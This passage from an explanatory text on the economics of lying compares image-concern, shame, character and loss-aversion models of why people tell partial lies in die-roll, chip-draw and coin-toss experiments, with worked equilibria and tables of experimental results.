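In the model, about 70 percent of people who roll a 0 lie, as do 51 percent of those who roll a 1, 28 percent of those who roll a 2 and about 1 percent of those who roll a 3. Roughly three-quarters of the liars claim a 5, and the rest claim a 4.

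The model with an image concern typically gives predictions that are off by about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 5.5 for the best version without one, a statistically significant difference. The version without an image concern cannot produce a surplus of 4s. The model with one can, but its surplus is only a little over half as large as the real one. It also predicts that 25 percent of people lie, while the real surplus of 4s and 5s implies at least 29 percent.

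Because the model was fitted to six shares by choosing two values, a reasonable fit is not strong evidence by itself. A similar estimate of the image weight from another experiment gives the model some support. In the version of Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel's task where the experimenter could not see the true number, the best fit had an *α* of 3.18, though the lying costs were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 4.98.

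### Stronger image concerns produce fewer but more varied lies

An increase in *α* has two effects in Khalmetski and Sliwka's model. Fewer people lie, but the remaining liars use a wider range of reports. The table shows the equilibrium in the Zurich task for different image weights, with the lying costs held at the values above:

| Image weight *α* (francs) | Share of all people who lie | Numbers that liars claim | Probability that a 5 is honest |
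|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 43% | 5 | 0.28 |
| 3.65 | 25% | 4 and 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 13% | 3 to 5 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 6% | 2 to 5 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 2% | 1 to 5 | 0.95 |

When the image weight *α* is one franc, the small loss of credibility from claiming a higher number matters less to liars than the extra franc, so they claim the maximum. At 30 francs, even a 13 percent chance that a 5 is false costs anyone who reports a 5 about four francs in image. A liar can do as well by claiming a 2, which the audience almost always believes. As *α* grows without limit, hardly anyone lies, but those who do claim every number except 0.

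Higher direct lying costs also reduce lying, but they narrow the range of lies. With fewer liars, the maximum report becomes more believable, so liars have less reason to make a smaller claim. If *α* stays at 3.65 francs but the standard deviation of the lying costs rises from 2.96 to 25, about 6 percent of people lie, the same as when *α* is 30 in the table. But they all claim a 5, while the liars in the table claim anything from 2 to 5.

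The reason lying is rare matters to an audience that has to act on what it hears. If people find lying intrinsically unpleasant, every report below the maximum is certain to be true, but if they care about their image, only the very lowest reports are certain. Khalmetski and Sliwka give an example in which image concerns make the audience worse off, because it should act only if it is completely sure of the facts. They suggest that similar problems could arise with medical diagnoses and academic reference letters.

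This is a rather special case. With an *α* of 30 francs, a report of 2 has a 97 percent probability of being honest. An audience that can tolerate a few mistakes is much better off than with an *α* of zero, when three-quarters of the reported 5s are false.

The model predicts more lying when prizes are larger, because tripling every payoff has the same effect on behavior as dividing both *α* and *t* by three. It doesn't predict whether partial lies become more or less common, because a weaker image concern narrows the range of lies while lower direct costs widen it. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the stakes, the share of people who reported the second-best outcome rose from 17.7 to 27.5 percent, which is consistent with the model but not implied by it.

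The predicted increase in lying seems to conflict with the finding that people lie about as much for large prizes as for small ones. Khalmetski and Sliwka point out that this finding comes from comparing separate experiments in different laboratories. Within experiments that varied the prize, Abeler and colleagues found more lying at higher stakes. Lying for more money may also feel worse, so *t* rises with the prize and offsets some of the temptation.

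### What if some people care about their image more than others?

An equilibrium requires the audience to know roughly how often people lie, and reporters to know what the audience will conclude. The guesses that the Zurich researchers collected suggest that people know less than this. If the average guesses were right, nearly all reports of 4 would be honest, as would about 59 percent of reports of 5.

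A liar who shared these beliefs and had an *α* of 3.65 francs would gain one franc by claiming a 5 instead of a 4, but would lose about 1.5 francs in image. If all liars had this *α*, they would all claim a 4, but the surplus of 5s was larger than the surplus of 4s. Differences in *α* could explain this. With these beliefs, liars with an *α* below about 2.5 francs would claim a 5, and those who cared more about their image would claim a 4.

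In their version of the model, Abeler and colleagues spread the image weight *α* evenly from 0 to 12 across people and give everyone the same direct lying cost of 3. The six outcomes pay from 1 to 6. In equilibrium, every report from 1 to 4 is honest, while the audience believes a report of 5 is honest with a probability of about 0.85 and a report of 6 with a probability of about 0.63.

Anyone who sees a 3 or better tells the truth, because a lie could gain them at most 3, which is no more than the direct cost of lying. Someone who sees a 1 would gain 5 by claiming a 6, or 2 after the direct cost. Claiming a 5 would leave them only 1 after the direct cost but would draw less suspicion. People with an *α* below about 4.5 choose the 6, those between about 4.5 and 6.7 choose the 5, and those who care even more admit to the 1. Someone who sees a 2 has less to gain, so they claim a 6 only if their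 *α* is below about 2.7, and otherwise tell the truth.

These choices produce the following distribution:

| Payoff reported | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 7% | 13% | 17% | 17% | 20% | 27% |

The model's predicted pattern of reports is close to the average pattern in the die-roll experiments that Abeler and colleagues pooled, including the surplus of second-best reports. On the standardized scale, the average report is about 0.23 in the model and 0.234 in the data.

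Neither motive alone could produce this pattern with the same numbers. Without the direct lying cost, everyone would make the same report. Without the image concern, everyone who saw a 1 or a 2 would claim a 6, so nobody would report the two lowest outcomes and at least half of all reports would be 6s. The second comparison is slightly unfair because it assumes everyone has the same lying cost, *t*. If *t* varied, some people would report the low outcomes even without an image concern, but there would still be no surplus of 5s.

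The same numbers also give sensible predictions for a task with only two outcomes, paying 1 and 6. The model predicts that 16 percent of people will report the low outcome when it has a 40 percent chance, and 68 percent when it has a 90 percent chance. In Abeler and colleagues' experiments, 13 and 55 percent did. The model correctly predicts that more people report the low outcome when it is more likely, but it predicts too much honesty when the high outcome is rare. It also predicts that every liar will claim the maximum if the audience can see the truth, but a sizable minority did not.

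Abeler and colleagues wanted to show that even a very simple combination of the two motives could reproduce the main patterns. They did not search for the best-fitting numbers, and they expected a richer model to fit better. A good fit is also weak evidence about how people differ from one another. Khalmetski and Sliwka give everyone the same image weight and let lying costs vary, while Abeler and colleagues fix the lying cost and let the image weight vary, and both models roughly match the die-roll data. Their predictions can differ for downward lies. With a single image weight, nobody lies downward, but if the image weight *α* varies enough, a few people may care so much about looking honest that they deny a high outcome they really had.

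## What exactly does the audience judge?

So far, the image cost of a report has depended only on how likely the report is to be a lie. Such an audience thinks no worse of someone who turned a 0 into a 5 than of someone who turned a 4 into a 5. Most people would probably see a difference, though they might disagree about which lie is worse. Some might say the first, because it gained five francs rather than one, and others the second, because someone who will lie for a single franc must find lying very easy.

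Reporters may fear that the audience will think they lied at all, that they took a lot of money by lying, or that they are the kind of person who lies easily. Each of these fears can lead to partial lies, so the usual die-roll results provide little evidence about which one is responsible.

### Being thought to have taken a lot

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg base their model on the amount of money. Someone who reports *j* gets a utility of

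*v<sub>j</sub>* − *θC<sub>j</sub>*,

where *C<sub>j</sub>* is the amount that the audience expects this person to have gained by lying, and *θ* measures how much the person minds. Suppose the audience thinks that a report of 5 has a 50 percent chance of being honest, a 30 percent chance of coming from someone who rolled a 4, and a 20 percent chance of coming from someone who rolled a 0. Then *C*<sub>5</sub> is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.3 francs. If *θ* is 3, anyone who reports a 5 loses 3.9 of their five francs to shame. There is no direct lying cost, so this is true whatever they rolled.

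As before, without a direct lying cost, universal honesty is never an equilibrium. If everyone told the truth, *C*<sub>5</sub> would be zero however large *θ* is, so everyone would want to claim a 5.

Everyone claiming a 5 is an equilibrium only if *θ* is at most 2. If everyone claims a 5, the audience learns nothing from the report and expects people to have gained 2.5 francs on average by lying. Claiming a 5 is then worth 5 − 2.5*θ*. A report of 0 is always worth zero, because nobody can gain by making it. When *θ* is above 2, claiming a 5 is worth less than zero, so people would rather report a 0.

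For larger values of *θ*, Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg prefer an equilibrium in which people make all six reports and nobody lies downward. Reporting a 0 is worth zero, so every other report must be worth zero too, or people would stop making some of them. *C<sub>j</sub>* must therefore equal *v<sub>j</sub>* ÷ *θ*. If *θ* is 3, the audience must expect someone who reports a 5 to have gained 1.67 francs by lying.

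The two authors also assume that people are equally likely to claim a 5 whichever lower number they rolled. A false 5 then overstates the roll by three francs on average, so *C*<sub>5</sub> is 1.67 if five-ninths of the reported 5s are false. The other four-ninths come from the one-sixth of people who rolled a 5, so 5s make up 37.5 percent of all reports. A quarter of the people who rolled a lower number must therefore have claimed a 5.

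The other numbers follow in the same way, working downward. Three-quarters of the people who rolled a 4 still report it, which is 12.5 percent of everyone. A false 4 overstates the roll by 2.5 francs on average, and *C*<sub>4</sub> must be 1.33, so eight-fifteenths of the 4s are false and the total is 26.8 percent. In general, of the people who rolled less than *j* and have not claimed anything higher, the share who claim *j* is

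2 ÷ (*v<sub>j</sub>*(*θ* − 2) + *θ*).

With *θ* at 3, this is 1/4 for a 5, 2/7 for a 4, 1/3 for a 3, 2/5 for a 2 and 1/2 for a 1. The whole distribution is then:

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with *θ* = 3 | 1.8% | 5.4% | 10.7% | 17.9% | 26.8% | 37.5% |
| Zurich baseline | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share of these reports that are honest in the model | 100% | 67% | 56% | 50% | 47% | 44% |

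Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg call the model's resemblance to the Zurich data eerie. Unlike Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, it gets the surplus of 4s almost exactly right. It does worse on the 0s, which were more than three times as common in Zurich as it predicts. Raising *θ* from 3 to 4 increases the predicted share of 0s to 4.8 percent, but the model then predicts that only 28.6 percent report a 5. With *θ* at 3, its predictions are typically off by about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one.

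The two models differ much more in the share of people who lie, which is about 51 percent in the equilibrium above and 25 percent in Khalmetski and Sliwka's best fit. The reports alone cannot show which share is right, because a group in which some people lie downward or swap numbers can produce the same totals as a more honest one.

The equilibrium also oddly implies that people with a *θ* of 3 should be eager for someone to check their roll. In equilibrium, they earn 3.75 francs on average but feel enough shame to cancel all of it, even if they told the truth. If the audience could see the die, they would all report honestly, earn 2.50 francs on average and feel no shame.

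### Identical people and many equilibria

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe their participants as a mixture of honest people, partial liars and income maximizers. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg find it intriguing that in their model everyone has the same *θ*, yet the same person might tell the truth, lie a little or lie maximally.

This works only because everyone is exactly indifferent between all six reports. Someone who rolled a 5 would be just as happy to report a 0, but the equilibrium requires that they never do. It also requires a quarter of the people who rolled a 4 to claim a 5. If people had even a slight dislike of lying itself, those who rolled a 4 would do better by admitting it than by claiming a 5, and the equilibrium would break down.

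If *θ* differed between people, the audience would learn nothing about the roll from any report, as in the earlier model without a direct lying cost. Anyone with a *θ* below 1.2 would claim a 5, anyone between 1.2 and 1.5 would claim a 4, and so on down to a 0 for anyone above 6. With the right mix of *θ* values, this version could match almost any set of results, but only one report in six would be true.

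Some evidence suggests that people do differ in a lasting way. Fries (2024), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, points out that among people who took part in the Zurich experiment twice, those who reported less than a 4 the first time were more likely than others to do so again. But those who had claimed a 4 and those who had claimed a 5 behaved alike on their second visit. People may differ in whether they are willing to lie but choose more or less at random how much to claim.

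A bigger difficulty is that the model has many other equilibria. These are the main ones that Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg describe, with the values of *θ* that each requires in the die-roll task:

| What people do | Required *θ* |
|---|---|
| Everyone claims a 5 | 2 or less |
| Everyone reports a 0, because the audience would assume that anyone who claimed more had rolled a 0 | 1 or more |
| Most people report a 0 whatever they rolled, and a few of those who rolled a 0 claim each higher number | More than 1 |
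| People lie upward to every number (the preferred equilibrium) | More than 2 |
| Only people who rolled a 0 lie, and they claim every other number | More than 6 |
| Liars add exactly one franc to their roll | More than 10 |

If *θ* is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to claim a 5. When *θ* is 3, the distribution in the earlier table is an equilibrium, but so is one in which 75 percent of people report a 0 and 5 percent report each other number. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg prefer theirs because it includes every report, requires no downward lies and exists however many outcomes there are. These reasons are sensible, but they do not explain how reporters and their audience would settle on it. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg accept that real participants may not be playing an equilibrium, and suggest that agreement would be easier if people were their own audience.

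The last two equilibria in the table disappear when there are enough possible outcomes, so experimenters could vary that number and see whether the pattern of lies changes. A simpler test needs only two outcomes. If some people report the high outcome and others the low one, the money from a high report must exactly balance the shame, so 1 ÷ *θ* of the high reports must be false. When *θ* is 3, a third of the high reports are false, however rare the high outcome is.

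The experiments by Abeler and colleagues do not fit this. When the high outcome had a 60 percent chance, about 31 percent of the high reports were false, assuming that nobody lied downward. When it had a 10 percent chance, about 78 percent were false. The first figure implies a *θ* of about 3.2 and the second about 1.3. A dislike of being thought to have taken a lot may still be part of the explanation, but this version of it can't explain both results.

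### Being thought a person who lies easily

A customer who suspects a mechanic of lying about the brakes may also wonder what else the mechanic would lie about. The customer is then judging the mechanic's character, and the suspected lie is only a piece of evidence. Abeler and colleagues model this by giving people a direct lying cost *t* and a wish for others to think that their *t* is high. Someone who falsely reports *j* gets

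*v<sub>j</sub>* − *t* + *ατ<sub>j</sub>*,

where *τ<sub>j</sub>* is the average lying cost that the audience expects among people who report *j*. An honest report has no direct cost but earns the same image. High reports have a worse image because they attract liars, who tend to have low lying costs.

In the two-ticket example, a high ticket pays $6 more than a low one, and lying costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10. Suppose people value each extra dollar in the audience's estimate of their lying cost at $1. If only those with a cost below $2 lie about a low ticket, the liars' average cost is $1, while the average among those who admit to a low ticket is $6. The difference is $5 wherever the cutoff falls. The image cost of a high report is less than $5 as long as the audience can't tell the liars from the real winners.

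The table compares the share of people with low tickets who lie in this model and in the earlier one, where people cared only about the probability that the audience believed them:

| Case | Fear of being thought to have lied | Fear of being thought to lie easily |
|---|---|---|
| High tickets are rare (10%) | 25% | 23% |
| High tickets are common (60%) | 48% | 36% |
| The audience sees the ticket | 10% | 10% |

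In both models, people lie more when high tickets are common and less when the audience can see the truth, so the obvious experiments can't distinguish between them. Abeler and colleagues found eleven models that could explain the die-roll data and ran four further tests on them. Only these two passed, and both combine a direct aversion to lying with a concern for image.

The belief that someone lies easily is also the one that matters most to anyone who might deal with that person again, because a dishonest character predicts future lies. Fries accepts that people may care about being seen this way for practical reasons as well as for its own sake. Only the second reason applies in a one-shot game, but the fear of being thought to lie easily is easier to explain as a habit from everyday life than the fear of being suspected of one particular lie.

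### When a small lie looks worse than a large one

Fries develops the character model in detail. In his version, everyone cares equally about how honest they look, but their lying costs differ. In his example, students message a professor on the morning of an exam to say they are sick. Some are sick, some are healthy but have a family emergency, and the rest just don't want to take the exam. Many students would lie in an emergency, but only those who find lying easy would lie just to avoid the exam.

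Suppose that 50 of 100 messages are honest and the other 50 are lies, 10 from students with emergencies and 40 from shirkers. Suppose also that the average lying cost, on some scale, is 5 among the honest senders, 3 among the liars with emergencies and 1 among the shirkers. The average across all senders is 3.2. If 30 of the liars had emergencies and 20 were shirking, it would be 3.6. The chance that a message is true is 50 percent in both cases, so the difference wouldn't matter to a student who fears only being thought to have lied. A student who wants to seem like an honest person would find it easier to lie in the second case, because the audience would infer a higher average lying cost from the message.

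The same reasoning applies to dice. Suppose that image doesn't matter and that lying costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 francs. Someone who rolled a 0 can gain five francs by lying, so people with a cost below five will lie, and their average cost is 2.5. Someone who rolled a 3 can gain only two francs, so only people with a cost below two will lie, and their average cost is 1. If the audience could see the die, it would think worse of the person who turned a 3 into a 5 than of the person who turned a 0 into a 5, whereas Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's audience would think the opposite.

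Which view is more realistic may depend on who pays. Fries says a large lie might look worse than a small one if it takes money from somebody else, because it also shows little concern for the victim. He cites evidence from Cohn and colleagues (2019) that people are less likely to cheat for a large gain than a small one when they think someone else will suffer. In most die-roll experiments, the researchers provide the money. Abeler and colleagues report that people behave very similarly in the dozen or so studies where it comes from another participant, but those studies measure how much people lie, not how harshly others judge them.

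Despite the difference, Fries's equilibrium has the same kind of cutoff as Khalmetski and Sliwka's, and people tell partial lies for the same reason. With suitable numbers, the model comes close to the average distribution in Abeler and colleagues' pooled data. Surplus 4s are therefore not evidence for one model over the other.

### Does it help to think that everyone lies?

The models differ most clearly in how beliefs about other people affect honesty. If someone fears only being thought to have lied, learning that lies are common should make them more honest, because the audience will be more suspicious of a high report. In Fries's model, the effect can go either way. Hearing that "nobody is perfect" suggests that few people are exceptionally honest. Telling the truth then does less to show that someone is honorable, so lying becomes more tempting. But hearing that an implausible number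 of people have reported a 5 reminds people that a 5 looks suspicious, which discourages lying.

Fries argues that this helps to explain several findings. In experiments by Rauhut (2013), Diekmann and colleagues (2015) and Akın (2019), participants learned how often others had lied. On average this made little difference, but people who had underestimated the amount of lying tended to lie more afterwards, and people who had overestimated it tended to lie less. If people feared being thought to have lied, the reverse should happen. In a study by Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2023), people chose to believe that lying was common in order to justify their own lies. That belief would be a poor excuse if it mainly made their reports less credible.

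In another experiment, by Le Maux and colleagues (2021), the audience could see every lie, yet participants still changed their behavior when they learned what others had done. Anyone who cared only about whether the audience thought they had lied should have had no reason to change, since the audience already knew.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. People who underestimate lying may differ in other ways from people who overestimate it, and someone who likes to do what others do would behave the same way without caring what anyone thinks. When Abeler and colleagues shifted people's beliefs at random, those who expected more lying lied slightly less, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fries also admits that it is hard to imagine an experiment of this type that could refute the character model, because the model allows people to react to the same information in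 opposite ways.

Another puzzle is that the best-paid report is not always the most common one. In Abeler and colleagues' collection, eight of the 24 papers with one-shot die-roll tasks include an experiment in which people reported another outcome more often than the best-paid one. In one, by Ruffle and Tobol (2014), Israeli soldiers reported a die roll to an army official, and a higher number let them leave earlier that week. Most of the soldiers who lied claimed the second-highest number.

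If people fear only that the audience will think they lied, it is difficult to explain why more of them would report a 5 than a 6 on a fair die. When that happens and everyone who rolls a 5 or a 6 reports it truthfully, the 6 is both better paid and more believable. Fries shows that the pattern can arise in the character model if some people care more about their image than others. Those who care least claim the 6, so the liars who report it are the most dishonest, even if there are fewer of them. Being seen as an honest person may also matter more to soldiers facing an official they know than to students facing an experimenter.

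Observers seem to draw conclusions about character. In a study by Bašić and Quercia (2022), people said they would be less willing to employ or lend money to someone who had reported a high roll. This shows that a high report makes a person seem less trustworthy, but not that the reporter was worried about it.

### Records, exposure and volunteering

Fries applies the model to policies that rely on shame. If the audience already knows a person's history, one more report will not change its opinion much, so the person has less reason to be honest. Public records of past behavior could therefore increase lying by the people they cover. Fries connects this to the criminologist John Braithwaite's distinction between shaming that condemns an act and shaming that labels the offender a bad person. Braithwaite argued that people labeled this way are more likely to offend again. If people fear only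 being thought to have lied, a better-informed audience could make them either more or less honest.

Exposing liars reduces lying in both models and makes partial lies less attractive, because an inspector is as likely to catch a small lie as a large one. The models' predictions differ when the inspector also announces the liar's true roll. This should not matter to someone who fears only being thought to have lied, as the audience already knows that they did. In Fries's model, people with low rolls become more willing to lie, because the audience will see that they faced a strong temptation. People with middling rolls become less willing, because the audience will see that they lied for very little. When lying costs are evenly spread, the second effect is larger, so there are fewer lies but their average size increases. In Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, the largest lies would become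 the most embarrassing.

People can also choose whether to put themselves in a position to lie. Fries imagines a task with two possible outcomes in which participants first say privately whether they want to report their own result. Saying yes makes it more likely that they will, but chance also plays a part. Those who don't get to report receive whatever the true outcome pays.

In the character model, the only people who volunteer are those who plan to lie, and the audience knows this. Volunteers accept the damage to their image only if they expect to gain enough from lying. When the high outcome becomes more likely, they would need to lie less often, so fewer of them volunteer. The better odds don't protect the image of those who still do, because even a volunteer who reports truthfully was prepared to lie.

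If the audience judges only the report, the odds don't affect who volunteers, but they do affect how many people lie once they are in the task. Who volunteers also depends on whether people gain from being believed or lose from being doubted, a distinction that made no difference when everyone had to report. Everyone volunteers if they gain from being believed, but honest people stay away if they lose from being doubted.

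### Looking greedy

Someone might also report a 4 because taking the full five francs looks greedy. Unlike in all the fears above, the audience here cares about how much money a person takes, not whether they lied to get it. In Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, a person who rolled a 5 and reports it has nothing to be ashamed of once the audience has seen the die. That person would still look greedy for taking the five francs.

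Abeler and colleagues consider a model in which people differ in how much they value money relative to their reputation, and want the audience to think they value money little. The greediest people claim the most, and others accept less to look better. This can reproduce the typical die-roll results, including the surplus of second-best reports. But since the audience judges people by the amount they take, the true roll has no effect on what a given person reports. The model therefore predicts that reports won't change when the odds change or when the audience can see the outcome, yet both changes had large effects in the experiments. It also predicts that some people will report less than a high outcome even when the audience can see it, but nobody did.

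Given these results, the wish not to look greedy cannot be the only motive. It could still explain some of the surplus 4s, because a few people in Zurich left money behind even when they had no die roll to report.

### Telling the models apart

The table lists changes that would separate the three fears about honesty, assuming that people who fear being thought to have lied, or to lie easily, also dislike lying itself.

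| Change | Fear of being thought to have lied | Fear of being thought to have taken a lot | Fear of being thought to lie easily | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two outcomes becomes more likely | A smaller share of high reports are false | The same share are false | A smaller share are false | Yes. The share fell sharply |
| The audience sees the true outcome | Less lying | No lying if *θ* is above 1 | Less lying | Yes. There was less lying, but it did not disappear |
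| Every payoff triples | More lying | No change | More lying | Yes, with mixed results |
| People whose lies are visible learn how others behave | No change | No change | Lying may rise or fall | Yes. Behavior changed |
| Some exceptionally honest people join the group | A given person lies more | No clear prediction | A given person lies less | No |
| The audience learns more about each person's past | Lying may rise or fall | No clear prediction | A given person lies more | No |
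| An inspector reveals the true rolls of the liars they catch | No change | Large lies become less attractive | Fewer lies, but larger ones | No |
| The better outcome becomes more likely in a task that people can volunteer for | No change in who volunteers | No clear prediction | Fewer people volunteer | No |

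## Do people lie more when the lie is easier to believe?

In the two-ticket example, people who cared about their social image lied more about a low ticket when high tickets were common, but the odds made no difference to people who disliked only lying itself. Experimenters can test this by changing the odds while keeping the payments the same.

The relevant measure is the share of people with low tickets who lie, because high reports become more common when more people have high tickets, even if lying doesn't increase. Experimenters can estimate this share without identifying individual liars.

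### Five high chips or thirty

Abeler and colleagues tested this with chips worth £4 or £10. Each participant privately drew one of 50 chips and was paid the amount they reported. For 146 people, five of the chips were worth £10, a 10 percent chance of drawing one. For another 328, 30 chips were worth £10, a 60 percent chance. About 131 people in each group should have drawn a £4 chip, so the groups had roughly the same number of people who could gain by lying.

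| | 10% chance of £10 | 60% chance of £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 328 |
| Expected number with a £10 chip | 15 | 197 |
| Expected number with a £4 chip | 131 | 131 |
| Number who reported £10 | about 66 (45%) | about 285 (87%) |
| Reports of £10 beyond the expected number | 51 | 88 |
| Estimated share of people with a £4 chip who lied | 39% | 67% |

The gap in lying rates between the two groups is 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. If people held back only because they dislike lying itself, there would be no gap. In the earlier two-ticket example, which had the same odds and the same difference in pay, though in dollars, the predicted lying rates were 25 and 48 percent. Participants in both groups lied more than predicted, but the gap was of a similar size.

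The calculation assumes that nobody with a £10 chip reported £4, but the gap between the groups would remain without this assumption. Even if everyone in the first group with a £10 chip had reported £4, all 66 reports of £10 would have come from the 131 people with £4 chips, which means 50 percent of those people lied. In the second group, if anyone with a £10 chip had reported £4, the estimate would rise above 67 percent.

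### Making the top number rare

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel tested whether the odds also affect the size of the lies people tell. In their task, participants privately drew one of ten equally likely numbers and earned more for reporting a higher one. In a second version, the top number had a 1 percent chance of being drawn, and a third version had 100 possible numbers.

The image model of Khalmetski and Sliwka makes a clear prediction here. The table uses the image weight and lying costs that best fit the ten-number version. It assumes that the numbers from 1 to 10 pay their own value, that the other nine numbers are equally likely when the top one is rare, and that the 100 numbers cover the same range of pay. These are the model's predictions, not counts of real lies:

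| Version | Maximal lies (share of all people) | Partial lies (share of all people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely numbers | 27% | 8% |
| Ten numbers, with a 1% chance of the top one | 12% | 22% |
| 100 equally likely numbers | 6% | 30% |

In every version, about a third of people lie, but the number they claim varies. When only 1 person in 100 really draws a 10, even a modest number of false 10s makes a report of 10 hard to believe, so many liars claim a 9 instead. Gneezy and colleagues did find more of this kind of partial lying when the top number was less likely.

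Some people who draw a 3 claim a 9 rather than a 10, and they become more likely to do so when 10s are rare. A private dislike of large lies could explain why they choose the 9, but not why the rarity of 10s matters, because claiming a 10 is just as large a lie when 10s are rare.

### Could disappointment explain the result?

Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2019), in *Loss aversion and lying behavior*, argue that loss aversion could explain why people lie more when the good outcome is likely, even if they don't care what anyone thinks of them. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, and whether a payment feels like a loss depends on what they expected. Drawing a £4 chip is more disappointing when most of the chips are worth £10 than when almost all of them are worth £4, so people have more reason to lie to avoid the loss.

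In their model, people judge a payment against the average amount they would earn by reporting honestly. Suppose again that a high ticket pays $6 more than a low one and has probability *p*. The reference point is then 6*p* dollars above the low payment. Someone with a low ticket who tells the truth suffers a loss of 6*p*, while someone who lies avoids that loss and also enjoys a gain of 6(1 − *p*). If losses count double, the lie is worth

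6(1 − *p*) + 2 × 6*p* = 6(1 + *p*).

People with low tickets lie if their direct lying cost is below $6.60 when high tickets have a 10 percent chance, and below $9.60 when high tickets have a 60 percent chance. If direct lying costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10, 66 percent of people with low tickets lie in the first case and 96 percent in the second.

In both theories, people therefore lie more when a high ticket is more likely, but for different reasons. Money and *t* alone would produce a lying rate of 60 percent. In the image model, suspicion keeps the rate below that, but it weakens as the odds of a high ticket improve. In the loss-aversion model, disappointment pushes the rate above 60 percent, and better odds increase the disappointment.

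Garbarino and colleagues also consider people who care less about each additional dollar of gain or loss. For these people, the prediction can reverse when the low outcome is very unlikely. With commonly estimated values, the reversal happens somewhere below a 9 to 27 percent chance of the low outcome.

Garbarino and colleagues reanalyzed 81 studies with 389 treatments and 36,668 participants, and estimated how many people lied to avoid the lowest payoff. On average, 65 percent lied when the chance of the lowest payoff was less than one in six, compared with 26 percent when it was at least three in four. The correlation between the chance of the lowest payoff and the rate of lying was between −0.42 and −0.52, depending on how they calculated it.

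Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. The lowest payoff is usually rare in tasks with many outcomes, where people can avoid it by telling a small lie. In tasks with two outcomes, they have to either claim the maximum or admit to the low outcome. When Garbarino and colleagues counted every payoff except the highest as a bad outcome, the pattern was less regular. About 33 percent lied when the chance of a bad outcome was between 25 and 50 percent, 18 percent when it was between 50 and 84 percent, and 21 percent when it was higher.

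The three researchers also reasoned that if image was responsible, the odds should matter most when other people could observe participants closely, such as when they had to report aloud to an experimenter. People lied less in those studies, but the odds mattered about as much as elsewhere. This is weak evidence against the image explanation, because only 34 of the 389 treatments were in the most closely observed group, and those treatments differed in many other ways.

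### Guessing coin tosses

To reduce the role of image, Garbarino and colleagues ran an anonymous online experiment with 978 people. Participants silently predicted a coin toss, tossed the coin and noted whether they were right. They did this three times and then reported how many predictions were correct. Some had to report only one correct prediction to earn $2, while others had to report two or all three. Anyone who reported too few earned nothing for the task.

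People again lied more when failure was less likely:

| Correct predictions needed | Chance of failing | Share of those who failed who lied | Average honest payment | Chance that a winning report is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12.5% | 76% | $1.75 | 0.90 |
| Two | 50% | 66% | $1.00 | 0.60 |
| Three | 87.5% | 44% | $0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two columns, which follow from the others, show why the experiment can't settle the question. When winning is easy, people expect more money, as the loss-aversion explanation requires, but a winning report is also easier to believe. The experiment supports loss aversion only if anonymity removed most of the concern for image. Participants knew that nobody could identify them, but they may still have disliked sending a report that someone would doubt.

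The size of the lie also changed. People who needed one correct prediction and failed had none, so they had to overstate their score by one. Those who needed three and failed had none, one or two, so they had to overstate their score by about 1.7 on average. People who find larger lies more uncomfortable would lie less when they needed three, whether or not they cared about their image or felt disappointed.

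### Can loss aversion explain the other experiments?

Abeler and colleagues tested loss aversion by changing what people expected to earn without changing how suspicious a report looked. Participants had a 50 percent chance of being paid according to their report and otherwise received a fixed amount, which was higher for some people than for others. A higher fixed amount raises expected pay, so someone who compares their pay with that expectation should be more disappointed by a low outcome and more willing to lie. But people with the higher fixed amount did not lie more.

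Garbarino and colleagues point out that Abeler and colleagues tested a different version of loss aversion. In that version, expectations depend on what people plan to report, and people can feel a loss from lying more than they expected to. In Garbarino and colleagues' version, only the expected result of the honest draw matters. Still, it would be odd if people felt disappointed relative to the average chip but ignored a fixed payment they had an even chance of receiving.

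The partial lies in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain by disappointment. With ten equally likely numbers that pay their own value, an honest person expects to earn 5.5 on average. If the chance of a 10 falls to 1 percent and the other numbers remain equally likely, the average falls only to 5.05. In both cases, claiming a 9 or a 10 pays more than the average, and the 10 pays one more than the 9. A liar who cares only about money, disappointment and a private cost of lying therefore has almost no reason to switch from a 10 to a 9. The switch is easy to explain if the liar worries that a 10 has become harder to believe.

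Loss aversion may still play a part in lying. Several experiments have found that people lie more to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount, although Garbarino and colleagues also cite one that did not. Disappointment could have increased the gap in the urn experiment even if image explained the choice between a 9 and a 10.

### Changing how often people can lie

A better way to separate the explanations is to make people more optimistic about their pay while making a high report more suspicious. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2017) did this in *Lying opportunities and incentives to lie* by varying how often people had a chance to lie.

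Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone received 30 cents and entered a lottery with a 25 percent chance of winning another 30 cents. Winners saw a winning code, which they typed in to claim the prize. Losers saw a losing code, but some then also saw the winning code and could type that in instead. Losers had a 90 percent chance of seeing the winning code in one group of 320 people, and a 50 percent chance in another group of 576. Everyone knew the probability for their group in advance.

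Winners never saw the losing code, so they could not falsely claim to have lost. This made the share of liars easier to estimate. It also avoided a problem with the image model, which does not always give a clear prediction when winners can lie in this way.

When losers often have a chance to lie, an audience that sees the winning code should be more suspicious, because more of the people who entered it could have been losers. This discourages lying by anyone who cares about their image. But people who plan to lie if they can will also expect to receive the prize more often. With a 25 percent chance of winning honestly, they expect to receive it 92.5 percent of the time if losers have a 90 percent chance to lie, and 62.5 percent of the time if losers have a 50 percent chance. Admitting to a loss is more disappointing when they were almost sure of the money, so loss aversion should make them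 lie more.

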